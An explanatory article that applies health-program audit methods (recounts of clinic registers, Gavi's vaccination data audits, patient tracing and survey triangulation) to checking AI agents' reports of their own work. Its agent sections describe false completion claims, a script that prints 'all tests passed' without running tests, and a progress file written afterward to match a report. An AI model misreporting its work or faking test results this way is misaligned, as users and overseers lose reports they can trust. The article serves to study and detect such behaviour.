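# Checking AI agents' reports of their own work with health-data audit methods

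## How clinics and AI agents report their own work

Under pay-for-performance, a government or donor funds health care by paying clinics for each service they report providing or each target they report meeting. The literature usually calls this performance-based financing or results-based financing. *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman, 2019) gives the example of a program that pays a clinic five dollars for each birth and reduces the payment if the quality of care is low. Vellez counted 79 World Bank lending operations in 51 countries that supported such schemes (*How incentive payments support Universal Health Coverage, in theory and in practice*). The schemes define a package of services, a rule for paying, and a way to verify results. They need verification because clinics supply the numbers that determine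 their own income, and the payers don't see the services being delivered.

AI agents put their users in a similar position. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a file reader or a command line. It usually ends with a short written account of what it did, which is often all the user reads. Sometimes the account includes work the agent never did, and this has happened both in controlled tests and in everyday use. Health programs have spent about two decades learning to catch inflated and invented reports, and some of their methods may also work on agents' reports. Which ones would work depends largely on how reports are produced in each setting.

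### From a birth to a payment

When a woman gives birth at a rural clinic, the midwife writes a row in the delivery register with a serial number, the date, and the woman's name and address. She may also put a stroke on a tally sheet. Registers, tally sheets and patient forms are the clinic's source records, from which someone later compiles a total. *Data quality of the routine health management information system* describes how these records move through the Tanzanian health system. At the end of each month, staff count the entries and fill in a report with a carbon copy. They send the original to the district office, which enters the totals into an electronic database, DHIS2, and they keep the copy at the clinic with the registers.

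The district sees only a total, say 44 births. *Exploring healthcare staff experiences with a hybrid paper/digital health management information system* points out that the details of each pregnancy stay on the woman's own card. The district office has no access to them.

Pay-for-performance programs add a second set of records to a clinic's routine registers. The routine registers rarely hold enough address details to find a patient again, so the programs generally do not rely on them, according to *Performance-Based Financing Toolkit* (Fritsche, Soeters and Meessen, 2014), a World Bank manual for people who run such programs. The clinic instead keeps more detailed registers and draws up a provisional invoice each month. A verifier checks the quantities, a district committee validates them together with a quality score, and the program pays, most commonly once a quarter. Part of the money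 then goes to staff as bonuses, so the midwife who writes an entry in the register may also gain from it. *The effect of a performance-based financing program on HIV and maternal/child health* describes a Mozambican program in which 60 percent of the money went to staff.

Each handover can go wrong. *From test result to surveillance record*, a review of malaria data in Africa, notes that someone can leave out an entry, count it twice, add up wrongly or copy the wrong figure. Whole documents can also be left out. *Institutionalized data quality assessments*, on disease reporting in Sierra Leone, mentions missing registers, reports that never reached the district and reports that nobody typed into the database.

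Made-up data can enter at any of these points too. If a clerk changes 40 births to 44 on the monthly form, anyone who counts the rows in the register will notice that the two don't match. It is much worse when someone adds a row to the register for a woman who never came, because every later step copies the false entry and the records match from the clinic to the ministry. Program staff call people recorded this way phantom patients.

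### Who checks the clinic

A typical program, as Grover and colleagues describe it, has three layers of checking. District or provincial supervisors visit every clinic each month or quarter to confirm the quantities. District teams assess quality once a quarter. An independent third party then visits a sample of clinics, often chosen at random, and repeats part of the checking.

To check reported quantities, the verifier recounts the source records and compares the result with the reported total. In the scheme that Fritsche and colleagues recommend, this happens before any payment, and one full-time verifier can cover seven or eight clinics. Many verifiers have medical degrees, and they also coach staff on how to keep the registers. In the manual, quality visits are separate from the recount. Counting rows resembles an audit, while a quality visit involves a long checklist and a lot of technical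 feedback, and a verifier doing both on one visit would be tempted to cut corners. Giving the two jobs to different institutions also keeps any single office from controlling the whole result.

In counter-verification, a second party rechecks work that someone has already verified. The counter-verifier reconciles records at several points, from the patient's entry in the attendance book to the district's summary sheet. They may also trace patients, which means finding people named in the records and asking whether they received the service. Some writers call patient tracing itself counter-verification, and many programs call it community verification. Counter-verification is partly meant to check the first verifier, who could approve a bad register because they know the clinic staff well.

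*Counter-verification in performance-based financing* (Kiendrébéogo, Bediakon and colleagues, 2025) describes how Côte d'Ivoire runs these layers at national scale, for about 2,400 primary care facilities and 120 hospitals. Three contracting agencies check quantities every month, district and regional health teams score quality every quarter, and community organizations look for the patients. Since 2020 an international firm has counter-verified all of this every quarter, including the contracting agencies' performance. The firm cannot visit every facility, so it chooses primary care facilities partly at random and partly by perceived risk. Checking more often where over-reporting seems more likely is called risk-based sampling. It raises the audit probability, the chance that a given report will be checked, for some clinics and lowers it for others.

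### From an instruction to a final message

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in how a billing program handles dates, run all the tests, and update the manual. The language model inside the agent only produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Instead, it writes a tool request in an agreed format, such as one to open a file or run a command. Software around the model, which developers call a harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then writes another request, and the loop continues for a few steps or for hundreds, until the model writes a message with no request in it. That last message is the report, which might read, "I fixed the date fault, all 212 tests pass, and the manual is up to date."

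During a run, the harness logs every message, tool call and tool result in a transcript, which is the closest thing an agent has to a clinic's register. The run also leaves an end state, which is the condition of the files, database or accounts after the agent has finished.

| | Clinic | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The work | A woman gives birth | Commands run and files change |
| The record | Register, tally sheet, patient form | Transcript |
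| The report | Monthly total | Final message |
| What remains to inspect | A mother whom someone can visit | End state |
| Who relies on the report | The program that pays | The user |

The people who do a clinic's work also write its register. In an agent's run, the harness records the tool calls and their results in the transcript, so the model ordinarily cannot add a test run that never happened. However, the transcript also contains the model's own remarks during the run, such as "the tests pass now", which are no better founded than the claims in its final message. Tool results can also mislead. If the agent writes a script that prints "all tests passed" without running any tests, the transcript will accurately record that output.

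Errors that look honest can enter an agent's report in several ways. A tool may cut a long output short and lose the part that lists the failures. In a long task, the harness may replace the early steps with a summary to save space, and the model then writes its report from the summary, much as a district officer works from monthly totals. When a lead agent hands parts of a job to other agents, it may receive only their final messages, so it has to compile its own report from theirs.

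An agent may also make a false completion claim, a statement that it did work that the transcript or end state shows it did not do. In the example, the final message describes the manual as up to date, but no tool call opened the manual and its text has not changed. The user could discover this in a minute, but no verifier comes each month to check, and many users will read the message and move on. Others will rerun the tests or have a second language model, called a model judge, grade the first one's work.

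### Three questions for an audit

An auditor can check whether a report matches the records, whether the records match what happened, and whether the work was good. A clinic or an agent can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two.

A recount checks whether a report matches the records. The result is usually given as the verification factor, which is the recounted number divided by the reported number. A clinic that reports 44 births when its register shows 40 has a factor of 40/44, or about 0.91, and any value below 1 means over-reporting. Programs generally tolerate small discrepancies. Grover and colleagues use a common cutoff and count a clinic's quarterly report as over-reported when the bonus due on the reported figures exceeds the bonus due on the recounted ones by 10 percent or more. Because they total the bonus across all services, errors can cancel out. Four extra births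 at five dollars each don't change the total if the clinic also forgot to claim twenty vaccinations at one dollar each. To do the equivalent for an agent, an auditor takes each claim in the final message and looks for the tool call and result that would support it.

A clinic's records can pass a recount perfectly even if some of the patients don't exist. Gorman, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A results to action framework for community verification*, writing about a program in Zimbabwe that paid for male circumcisions to prevent HIV. A recount measures whether a clinic's records agree with one another, not whether anyone received the service. To check that, an auditor needs evidence from outside the records, such as from tracing patients or from triangulation, which compares the report with independent data on the same thing, such as a household survey. The Mozambican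 program went part of the way by checking its registers against patient files and pharmacy records. This makes forgery more laborious, although the same facility may keep all three sets of records.

So a statement that a clinic over-reported should specify what its reports were checked against. *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results* (Gorman, Arce and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the Zimbabwean program, uses two separate measures. Over-reporting can mean that the database shows more services than the clinic's files support, or that a patient's answers do not plausibly fit the file. A clinic can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. When checking an agent's report, the end state largely takes the place of the patient's answers. For example, a user who suspects the script that prints "all tests passed" can run the real tests.

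An accurate report can still describe poor work. A clinic can correctly record a birth that its staff attended badly. An agent can truthfully report that it changed the date code and that every test passes, but the new code may still bill some customers twice because no test covered that case. Some health programs check quality and quantity together. In Benin, according to *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing*, the verifier who compares the invoice with the register also strikes out services that fall below standard. A fourth antenatal visit counts only if the woman came four times and at the right stages of pregnancy. A low recount there may therefore mean that the clinic overstated the number of visits, or that some visits took place at the wrong stage.

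### Mistake or deception

Over-reporting means reporting more than was done, whether by mistake or on purpose. Gorman and colleagues give bookkeeping errors from lack of time or training as an example of a mistake, and staff who fabricate data to raise their pay as an example of deliberate over-reporting. In the field, an auditor mostly sees a gap between two numbers, which either cause can produce.

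The direction of errors doesn't reliably separate honest mistakes from figures inflated for gain. Inflation pushes figures only upward, and random slips should fall on both sides of the true figure, but honest errors can also lean one way. *Quality of routine facility data for monitoring priority maternal and newborn indicators* describes how this happened in Gombe State, Nigeria. Primary clinics often kept antenatal patients' treatment cards and copied them into the register later. If the monthly report was due before the copying was finished, staff took the figures straight from the cards. Comparing the report with the register would then show too many visits in the report, though nobody had invented any. At the larger referral hospitals, cards and registers were scattered across the grounds, so the person who filled in the summary missed some and the totals came out too low.

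Physical signs of forgery are ambiguous too. In Côte d'Ivoire the counter-verifiers found some invoices in pencil and others in two colors of ink, which could be due to tampering or to a pen running out. In Zimbabwe some verifiers found nurses filling in circumcision forms with no patients present. This suggests fabrication, but one nurse explained that on busy days the procedures left too little time for the paperwork. Failure to trace a patient is also weak evidence, because some men had given false names to avoid a follow-up visit, and some schoolboys had done so to hide the circumcision from their parents. Most verifiers suspected that staff had made up data, but Gorman and colleagues report that most also admitted they had no hard evidence.

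Researchers in Burkina Faso did get such evidence by watching staff at work, which auditors can rarely do. *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing* reports that staff openly altered registers before audits and mentioned the payment scheme as they did so. One midwife had scored zero on her labor charts because she had taken blood pressure every two hours when the auditors wanted every four. After that she always scored 100 percent, and the researchers repeatedly saw her falsify the charts. The births may all have been real, and an auditor who saw only the finished charts would have found nothing wrong.

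Many programs avoid the problem by basing penalties on the size of the gap, regardless of motive. The Mozambican program paid nothing for an indicator when the reported and verified figures differed by 10 percent, and a facility with such gaps in a third or more of its indicators lost the whole quarter's payment. Burundi's rules call for fines on discrepancies above 5 percent in either direction, so a clinic can lose money for claiming too little. The Zimbabwean program tried to take motive into account. It cut future payments to staff for any circumcision that failed verification, but dismissed them only if it concluded there had been fraud.

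The definition of a false completion claim also leaves out motive. An auditor compares the statement with the transcript and the end state, without having to decide whether a language model can intend to deceive. The transcript also shows the order of events, which a clinic's register seldom does. If a tool result showing three failed tests came before the message that all tests pass, the model had the contrary evidence in its input when it made the claim. If the tool had cut off the lines reporting the failures, the model did not have that evidence. Even when the evidence was there, the model may have failed to use a line in a very long input, and the transcript alone will often not show whether this happened.

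## Recounting the records behind a reported total

A recount doesn't address motive either. Gavi, the vaccine alliance (then written GAVI), ran an early and very large test of the method. The fund was launched in 2000 to support childhood vaccination in poor countries. It paid governments, rather than clinics, based on a single number, the count of children who had received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough before their first birthday.

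Bosch-Capblanch, Ronveaux and colleagues describe the terms of Gavi's funding in *The Accuracy and Quality of Immunisation Information Systems* (2009). A country received investment money for two years, and from the third year it earned 20 dollars for each vaccinated child above its baseline. A government that reported 50,000 children above its baseline could expect a million dollars. Because governments compiled these figures themselves, Gavi made the reward depend on an audit.

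### How the audit worked

The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote the procedure, and Gavi hired two companies to carry it out. *The immunization data quality audit* (Ronveaux, Rickert and colleagues, 2005) describes the steps. The auditors chose four districts at random, with each district's chance of selection proportional to the doses it had reported, so a district with 20,000 reported doses was twice as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. They then chose six clinics at random in each district, 24 in all. Two teams could visit no more than that in two weeks, and this limit, rather than a target for precision, determined the sample size.

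At each clinic the auditors took out the tally sheets or vaccination registers for the previous calendar year and counted every third dose given to a child under one. They compared this count with the clinic's monthly reports, which they found on file at the district office. They also compared the district's own total with the figure that the ministry held for that district, because a correct number can still go wrong on its way to the capital. The verification factor for a district combines the two comparisons:

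district factor = (doses recounted at the sampled clinics ÷ doses those clinics reported) × (district total held by the district ÷ district total held by the ministry)

Suppose the six clinics reported 1,000 doses and the auditors found records of 850. The first fraction is 850/1,000, or 0.85. If the district office and the ministry both have 12,000 doses on file for the whole district, the second fraction is 1 and the district's factor is 0.85. If someone at the ministry typed 15,000 instead, the second fraction is 0.8 and the factor drops to 0.68, even though the clinics' records haven't changed. The auditors also adjusted for how much of the district the six clinics represented. The national factor was a weighted average of the four district factors.

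A country with a national factor of 0.80 or more passed and received its reward. A country with a factor of 0.85 would pass even though the auditors could not find records for 150 of every 1,000 doses. A country below 0.80 had to write a plan to improve its reporting, and Gavi encouraged it to have a second audit two years later.

A factor above 1 means that the clinics recorded more doses than they reported. If the auditors had found 1,100 doses in the example, the first fraction would have been 1.10. Vaccination sessions held in villages are a common source of such gaps. GAVI's *Immunisation Data Quality Audit Kenya* (2002) describes a district where some clinics sent separate reports for these sessions, and the district left some of those reports out of its total.

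### What the audits found

Ronveaux and colleagues collected the 2002 and 2003 audits of 27 countries. In Nigeria and Sudan, the data were too poor to calculate a factor. In the other 25, the national factor ranged from 0.40 to 1.06. Nine countries had factors between 0.85 and 1.15, which the researchers counted as consistent. Seven were between 0.70 and 0.84, and nine were below 0.70. District factors varied more, from 0.04 to 1.43.

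The study also sorted 557 individual clinics, using the same band of 15 percent either way. It found consistent figures at 53 percent of them, over-reporting at 40 percent and under-reporting at 7 percent. Random errors alone should produce closer rates of over-reporting and under-reporting. But a missing tally sheet also makes a clinic look as if it over-reported, and many were missing. Of the 223 clinics classed as over-reporting, 80 were put there mainly because the auditors could not find the records. Another 120 had records that disagreed with the reports, and the remaining 23 had both problems.

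Most of the problems began at the lower levels of the system. Differences between district and ministry figures lowered the national factor substantially in only five countries. A country's factor tended to be higher when its clinics and districts kept better records, which the auditors scored separately, but it did not correlate with the quality of the ministry's system. Some mistakes occurred before anything was entered on a tally sheet. When the auditors asked clinic staff to fill in vaccination cards for 20 imaginary children, only 59 percent completed all of them correctly.

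Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues extended the series to 2005, with 47 audits in 41 countries, covering 1,082 clinics in 188 districts. This set overlaps with the earlier one, so the two should not be added. The median factor was 0.83, and 21 countries failed their first audit. In nine of the audits, more than a fifth of the country's districts were inaccessible, usually because of fighting or terrain. In Yemen the share was 55 percent. The factors for these countries describe only the places auditors could reach.

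Six of the countries that failed had a second audit, and the factor rose in all six. The figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Country | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 0.58 (0.19–0.96) | 0.96 (0.81–1.11) |
| Cameroon | 0.48 (0.15–0.81) | 0.89 (0.53–1.25) |
| Guinea | 0.57 (0.01–1.13) | 0.95 (0.92–0.99) |
| Kenya | 0.50 (0.08–0.91) | 0.85 (0.68–1.03) |
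| Madagascar | 0.58 (0.42–0.75) | 1.00 (0.83–1.17) |
| Sudan | 0.69 (0.18–1.21) | 0.96 (0.89–1.03) |

It is tempting to credit the audits, but the intervals are wide and they overlap everywhere except in Madagascar. There is also a selection effect. These countries had a second audit because they scored badly on the first, and when a measurement is this noisy, some of the lowest scores are partly bad luck and will rise next time without any real change. The clinics' record-keeping scores are better evidence of improvement. They went up by a median of 2 points on a 5-point scale, at clinics that the auditors had sampled afresh, and the rise was statistically significant in all six countries. So record-keeping probably did get better. Whether the reports became more truthful is harder to tell, since a clinic can raise its factor a long way just by keeping its tally sheets. Bosch-Capblanch and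 colleagues are themselves careful not to claim that the audits caused the change. (All of them had worked for Gavi, WHO or one of the auditing companies.)

The intervals were also wide enough that a country's reward could depend on which districts were drawn. Ronveaux and colleagues put the average at about 30 percentage points either side of the national factor, so if a country had a typical interval and a measured factor of 0.85, its true factor might have been anywhere from 0.55 to 1.15. The intervals were wide mostly because each audit visited only four districts, and districts in the same country differed a lot. The statistical method treats districts as the units of the sample, so with only four, an interval has to extend about 3.2 standard errors each way, compared with about 2 for a large sample. Visiting more clinics in the same four districts would not have narrowed the intervals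 much.

### Lost records and low scores

Kenya's 2002 audit shows that a low factor can have several causes. The national factor was 0.496, up from 0.401 in a pilot the year before. Four of the 24 clinics were missing every tally sheet for the year, and the other 20 were missing some. The worst district was Kericho, where the auditors could recount only 1,261 of the 3,169 doses reported by its six clinics, or about 40 percent.

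The ministry in Nairobi had then added its own error to Kericho's figures. The district's table showed 17,283 doses for the year, while the ministry's showed 29,267. Ministry staff had entered eight months of data twice, once from the monthly reports and once from the district's annual summary, and had probably added a month from another district. The second fraction in the formula was therefore about 0.59, which brought Kericho's factor to just under a quarter.

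The auditors reported no evidence of inflated figures that affected the result, but they described one clinic where the reported doses of every vaccine were far above the recount for seven months. After a member of staff was transferred, reports and records agreed closely for the other five months. The discrepancy could have come from one person misunderstanding the form or inventing figures.

Countries that passed also had clinics with inaccurate reports. GAVI (2005) gave the Republic of Congo a factor of 0.923. The recount matched the report exactly at 15 of the country's 24 clinics, but three clinics scored below 0.60 and one below 0.30. The auditors attributed the gaps to missing records and arithmetic mistakes, and found no evidence of fraud.

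Later versions of the method treat missing documents differently. WHO's *Data quality review* (2017), a toolkit that covers other services besides vaccination, calculates the factor only for clinics that have both the source records and the monthly reports, and counts missing documents separately. This makes the factor easier to interpret, because a clinic that lost records by accident no longer looks like one that exaggerated. But unless the program also acts on the count of missing documents, a clinic can improve its score by losing a register that doesn't support its reports, which was not possible under Gavi's rule. The toolkit also narrows the acceptable band to 10 percent either way, and recommends that supervisors revisit a small share of clinics, such as a tenth, to check the survey teams' work.

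The result also depends on which record the auditor uses. *Immunization data quality and decision making in pertussis outbreak management*, a study of southern Ethiopia, compared the same kind of reports with two sets of records. For the third dose, the registers showed 104.2 percent of the reported number and the tally sheets showed 45.1 percent. An auditor using only the registers would have concluded that reporting was nearly perfect, while one using only the tally sheets would have concluded that more than half the reported doses lacked support. The counts alone don't show which record was more accurate, because tally sheets are easy to lose and registers are easy to fill in afterwards.

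Record storage was still a problem in 2016. *Factors that affect immunization data quality in Kabarole District, Uganda* describes an audit of 49 health centers that year, which found a mean verification factor of 0.87, with 13 centers over-reporting and two under-reporting. The causes it lists include arithmetic errors, missing tally sheets, and records that nobody could reach because the person in charge had left with the key.

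By then the recount was one of several tools. WHO had turned its audit into a tool that countries could use on themselves, and in 2014 it revised the method again with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to *Country Immunization Information System Assessments*. Gavi was asking applicants for annual desk reviews of their data, periodic in-depth assessments, regular surveys and an improvement plan, according to *Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions*.

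### Checking the checkers

The reliability of a recount depends on who does it. Côte d'Ivoire's counter-verification gives some idea of how much a second check differs from the first. Kiendrébéogo and colleagues reviewed the reports of 14 missions that the international firm carried out between September 2020 and December 2023. The program tolerates a gap of 10 percent in either direction.

The average gap across the missions was smallest for the assessments of the contracting agencies' own performance, at 6.1 percent, and largest for the quantities of services at referral hospitals, at 22.5 percent. The regional health teams were the only other group to average less than 10 percent. The clinics and hospitals that provide the services had larger gaps for both quantity and quality.

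Repeated checking also did not steadily close the gaps. For quantities at referral hospitals, the gap started at 32.3 percent and shrank until the fourth mission, the only one within tolerance, when it was 7.4 percent in the opposite direction. It rose back to 31.8 percent by the twelfth mission and ended at 12.6 percent. Primary care facilities were within tolerance on four of 14 missions, and their quality scores moved further from the first verifiers' scores after the eighth mission.

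Kiendrébéogo and colleagues judge the first check against the second. This probably overrates the second check, because the firm could count only what was still on file. Some of the work it reviewed dated from the end of 2016, nearly four years before its first mission. If a hospital lost a register in the meantime, the second count would be too low even if the first had been right.

Hospitals lost registers. The missions found papers out of order, lying on floors and in corridors because there were no shelves. No facility had a trained archivist. Staff members each kept the documents they had produced, so when one person was absent, others could lose access to those records. Electronic files were no better organized, and were kept on individual computers or in email accounts. These problems came up on all 14 missions. The firm had pointed out many of them before, but nobody had followed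 up on its recommendations.

Other gaps arose from problems in the surviving records. Some entries lacked information that the program's rules require before a service counts. Besides the pencil entries and mixed inks that suggested possible forgery, the firm found invoices without an official seal, payment claims with no validation report, and forms that the contracting agency had never signed. Unlike a suspicious entry, a missing agency signature raises doubts about whether the first check took place properly. Copying figures into the payment system caused few problems. On the eight missions where the firm could compare the invoices with the online payment portal, the differences stayed within 10 percent and came mostly from typing errors.

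The firm was also supposed to recheck the tracing of patients. It could not do this on eight of the 14 missions because nobody had done the original tracing, and the mission reports do not explain why. The gap matters because no other layer of checking involved asking the patients. The study is based on the firm's reports, without interviews or field visits. Several of its authors had carried out, commissioned or funded the missions, though two outside researchers did the analysis.

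### What a matching total can hide

A recount can fail to detect invented patients, as Gorman and colleagues pointed out in Zimbabwe, and repeating it doesn't help. Suppose the clinic that reported 1,000 doses vaccinated only 850 children, and the nurse added 150 invented names to the register, with believable birth dates and addresses. The auditor counts 1,000 entries, so the factor is 1.00. Now suppose the next clinic correctly reported vaccinating 1,000 children, but rain ruined the records of 150. Its factor is 0.85, lower than that of the clinic with invented patients.

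Ronveaux and colleagues acknowledge that their audit may miss doses that staff recorded but never gave, and that anyone who suspects this has to ask in the community.

Staff can also produce the records after the fact. At one of the Kenyan clinics, a health worker told the auditors that all the tally sheets had been missing, so she had written new ones the day before, copying the numbers from the monthly reports. Someone had evidently warned the clinic of the visit. A recount of the new sheets would have matched the reports exactly, but she had written them for the wrong year. The auditors had asked for 2000 on their previous visit and now wanted 2001, for which they found some original sheets. An AI agent could likewise write its own progress file afterward to match its report, but it ordinarily couldn't do this with its transcript.

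North Korea passed its audit even though its figures looked wrong from the start. In the national table, vaccination coverage in all 11 provinces lay between 68.03 and 68.18 percent, and five provinces had exactly 68.13. GAVI (2004) reports a factor of 0.93, complete reporting and neatly kept records. The recount matched the reports month by month at 17 of the 23 clinics where the auditors could count. At a 24th clinic, the records were padlocked and the key was missing. The authorities had kept 38 of the 206 counties out of the sample for security reasons.

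The monthly totals from Tanchon county were just as regular, ranging from 331 to 336 doses, with exactly 334 in six of the months. If children turn up independently, a monthly count of that size should vary by about 18 from chance alone. When the auditors added up the clinics' figures, the monthly totals ranged from 320 to 379, which is close to the variation one would expect. The clinics' numbers therefore look more natural than the county's, and someone at the county may have been smoothing the totals or working from a target. The two sets of totals differ by only about 2 percent over the year, so a factor based on annual doses is barely affected.

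In Yomju county, the totals for 2002 were identical to those for 2003. The auditors concluded that staff had reused the 2003 figures to satisfy the audit without admitting that the 2002 data were missing. Officials attributed the regularity elsewhere to a uniform population and a centralized system. The auditors were not persuaded and recommended a further study in more districts. These findings did not affect the pass, because the pass mark applied only to the factor.

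The audit collected records of vaccine stocks, which could have exposed invented doses because a clinic cannot give more doses than it has received. But the stock ledgers were often missing or incomplete, so the auditors could work out how much vaccine had gone to waste at only 32 percent of clinics in the 27 countries, and at two of the 24 in Kenya. Even a complete ledger would not expose every invented dose. In 2003, North Korean clinics were using vials of 20 doses and discarding what was left after each session. A clinic that opened a vial for 12 children could have recorded 20 doses, and its stock would still have balanced.

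## Comparing reports with surveys and other sources

Families can provide evidence that doesn't come from the clinic. For vaccination, triangulation usually means comparing a government's reported figure with a household survey.

Clinic reports and household surveys both try to measure coverage, the share of children of a certain age who have had a given dose. With reports, a government divides the number of doses its clinics record by an estimate of the number of children. With surveys, interviewers visit a sample of homes. Cutts, Izurieta and Rhoda (2013), in *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, explain that the large international surveys pick areas at random, then households within them. Interviewers look for children aged 12 to 23 months and ask to see the vaccination card each mother keeps at home. If she can't show it, they ask her which vaccines the child has had.

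A recent survey of this kind might include 1,800 children in the age group. If 1,260 of them had received the third dose of the vaccine that Gavi paid for, estimated coverage would be 70 percent. The margin of error would be about two points either way if the organizers had chosen each child independently at random. In practice it is wider, because they choose several children from each area, and neighbors tend to have similar vaccination histories.

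### How coverage can pass 100 percent

Suppose planners use an old census to estimate that a district has 8,000 infants. Families have moved in since the census, and the true number is 10,000. The clinics vaccinate 9,000 infants and report that number correctly. Reported coverage is 9,000/8,000, or 112.5 percent, while a perfect survey would find 90 percent. The two figures differ by 22.5 percentage points, even though a recount of the registers would match the clinics' report and give a verification factor of 1.

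A population estimate that is too high can hide over-reporting. If the planners had expected 12,000 infants when there were only 10,000, and the clinics had vaccinated 8,000 but reported 9,600, both reported coverage and the survey's estimate would be 80 percent. Comparing them would not reveal the 1,600 invented doses.

Something like this may have happened in Maputo, the capital of Mozambique. In *Towards universal childhood immunisation*, a review by Norway's statistical office, Roll-Hansen, Cooper and colleagues (2009) recalculated the city's coverage using new census data, and it rose from 66 to 120 percent. For the same number of doses, that means the census counted only 55 percent as many infants as the old estimate. The clinics had apparently reported more doses than the city had infants, which didn't show earlier because the old estimate of infants was too high. The extra doses could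 have gone to older children or to families from outside the city, or staff could have invented them.

Families often get vaccines away from home. WHO's *Report of the SAGE Working Group on Quality and Use of Immunization* (2019) reports that in the region around Santiago, Chile, one child in five received vaccines outside their home district. When officials counted doses by where clinics gave them, district coverage ranged from 29 to 325 percent. Counting by where the children lived narrowed the range to 79 to 140 percent. In Malawi, the six districts with the largest gaps between reports and a survey all bordered Mozambique, and Roll-Hansen and colleagues note that Mozambican mothers commonly crossed the border for the free vaccines.

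### The gap under Gavi's payments

Bad population estimates can explain a gap between reports and surveys, but they less easily explain why the gap would grow when a government starts earning money from its reports. Two studies tested whether it grew when Gavi paid governments 20 dollars for each additional child they reported as vaccinated.

Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official and survey-based coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. They had nearly 600 surveys, but most countries had none in most years, so they filled the gaps with a statistical model that used earlier and later surveys and the official figures. In the 51 countries that received Gavi's payments, governments had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million,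 with an uncertainty interval of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid out 290 million dollars. At 20 dollars a child, the survey-based estimate would have justified about 150 million.

To test whether the payments mattered, the researchers ran a regression on the gap between official and survey coverage in each country and year, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them. The gap was significantly larger where Gavi was paying. According to UW News's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a release from the researchers' university, 39 of the 51 countries overstated their increase, six of them by a factor of four, and eight understated it. Official coverage in Niger and Mali was close to 100 percent, while survey estimates were nearer 50 percent.

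But much of the gap existed before the payments began. In 1999, worldwide coverage was 81 percent in official reports and 69 percent in surveys, a gap of 12 points. By 2006 the figures were 90 and 74 percent, a gap of 16 points. Lim and colleagues also found large gaps during an earlier international campaign for universal childhood vaccination. Governments may exaggerate to meet a target even when they aren't paid for each child vaccinated.

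Roll-Hansen and colleagues reviewed Lim and colleagues' study for Norway's aid agency and thought the gap was real, but objected to several details. The study counted Gavi's payments from each country's first two years, but those payments depended on the country's target, so an inflated report in those years earned it nothing extra. For some countries, the estimates were too uncertain to support any accusation. Sudan, for example, reported 265,951 additional children, and the survey-based interval ran from about minus 204,000 to 454,000. The gap also looked widest in countries' sixth and seventh years in the program, which fell at the end of the data. The model had no later surveys to draw on there and could have missed a real rise in vaccination.

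Gavi replied that only eight countries, and perhaps four more, might have received too much. It put the overpayment at $30 million to $40 million, using the estimates that WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, publish for each country. Those estimates implied 9.5 million additional children, far below the 13.9 million that governments had reported. Gavi said it had found no misuse of funds.

The surveys also disagreed with Gavi's own audits. According to Roll-Hansen and colleagues, countries that did better on the recount tended to do worse on the survey comparison. Padded registers would produce this pattern, because they raise the recount and leave the survey unchanged. Bad population estimates would weaken the link between the two measures but shouldn't reverse it. Still, the audits were so imprecise that the reversal could be due to chance.

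In two countries, the official figures dropped around the time of an audit and later climbed again. Pakistan's fell to the survey level in about 2003, then rose steeply in 2005 and 2006, out of line with recent surveys. Mozambique's fell after a failed audit in about 2002. They had risen well above the survey-based estimates by 2008, and fell again after the country introduced a more detailed register that year.

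### Using measles as a comparison

Lim and colleagues could not rule out that something else had changed in the countries that joined Gavi's program. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, addressed this by using measles vaccine as a comparison. Gavi's scheme paid only for the third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. The same clinics gave both vaccines, and governments calculated coverage by dividing the doses by much the same population estimates, so a general decline in record-keeping should have affected the figures for both.

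They used 91 surveys from 41 African countries, before and after the payments began in 2000. Sandefur and Glassman fitted this equation:

change in reported coverage = b₀ + b₁ × (change in survey coverage) + b₂ × (2000 or later) + b₃ × (third dose) + b₄ × (third dose, 2000 or later)

The two terms written in words, such as "third dose", equal 1 when they apply and 0 when they don't. The coefficient of interest, b₄, measures how much faster reported third-dose coverage grew after 2000 than one would expect from the surveys, the general trend after 2000, and any lasting difference between the two vaccines.

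Reported third-dose coverage was 13 percent higher after 2000. Most of that increase was probably real, since the surveys also showed an increase, but the reported one was 4.6 percent larger. This excess was 2.3 percent larger for the third dose than for measles, which suggests that about half of the growth in the gap was unrelated to the reward. Measured in yearly changes, as in the equation, the jump for the third dose was 4.5 percent a year larger than for measles. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the Center for Global Development's summary of the work, gives the overall effect as a 5 percent overestimate of coverage.

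The 5 percent overestimate is an error in the level of coverage, while the near-doubling that Lim and colleagues found is an error in how much coverage increased. Suppose coverage in a country rises from 60 to 65 percent, but the government reports a rise from 60 to 70. The reported level is only five points too high, but the reported increase is twice the true one. Gavi paid for the increase, so small errors in coverage could lead to large errors in payment.

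The same study found a similar pattern in schools, using 46 surveys in 21 African countries. Several governments abolished school fees and began paying schools a grant for each pupil. Before the change, official enrollment was 2.4 percentage points above the survey figure, and afterward the gap grew by roughly 10 points. In Kenya, official enrollment rose from 56.4 to 74.2 percent between 1998 and 2003, while survey enrollment fell from 82.3 to 78.7 percent. The official figure was below the survey figure in both years, so someone looking only at 2003 would have concluded that Kenya was under-reporting and missed that the two figures had moved in opposite directions.

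Sandefur and Glassman think governments misreported vaccination to donors, whereas schools misled their own governments. The measles comparison supports the idea that the reward affected reporting, but it can't show which official or nurse raised the numbers.

### When the survey is wrong

Surveys also have errors. Cutts and colleagues report that interviewers saw a vaccination card for only 52 percent of children in a 2008 survey in India, and for 26 percent in a 2007 survey in Nigeria. For the rest, they relied on a parent's memory. Suppose true coverage with the third dose of a vaccine is 80 percent, half the children have cards, and the parents of the other half forget one in five of the third doses their children received. The survey will find 72 percent coverage, and an accurate government report will look eight points too high.

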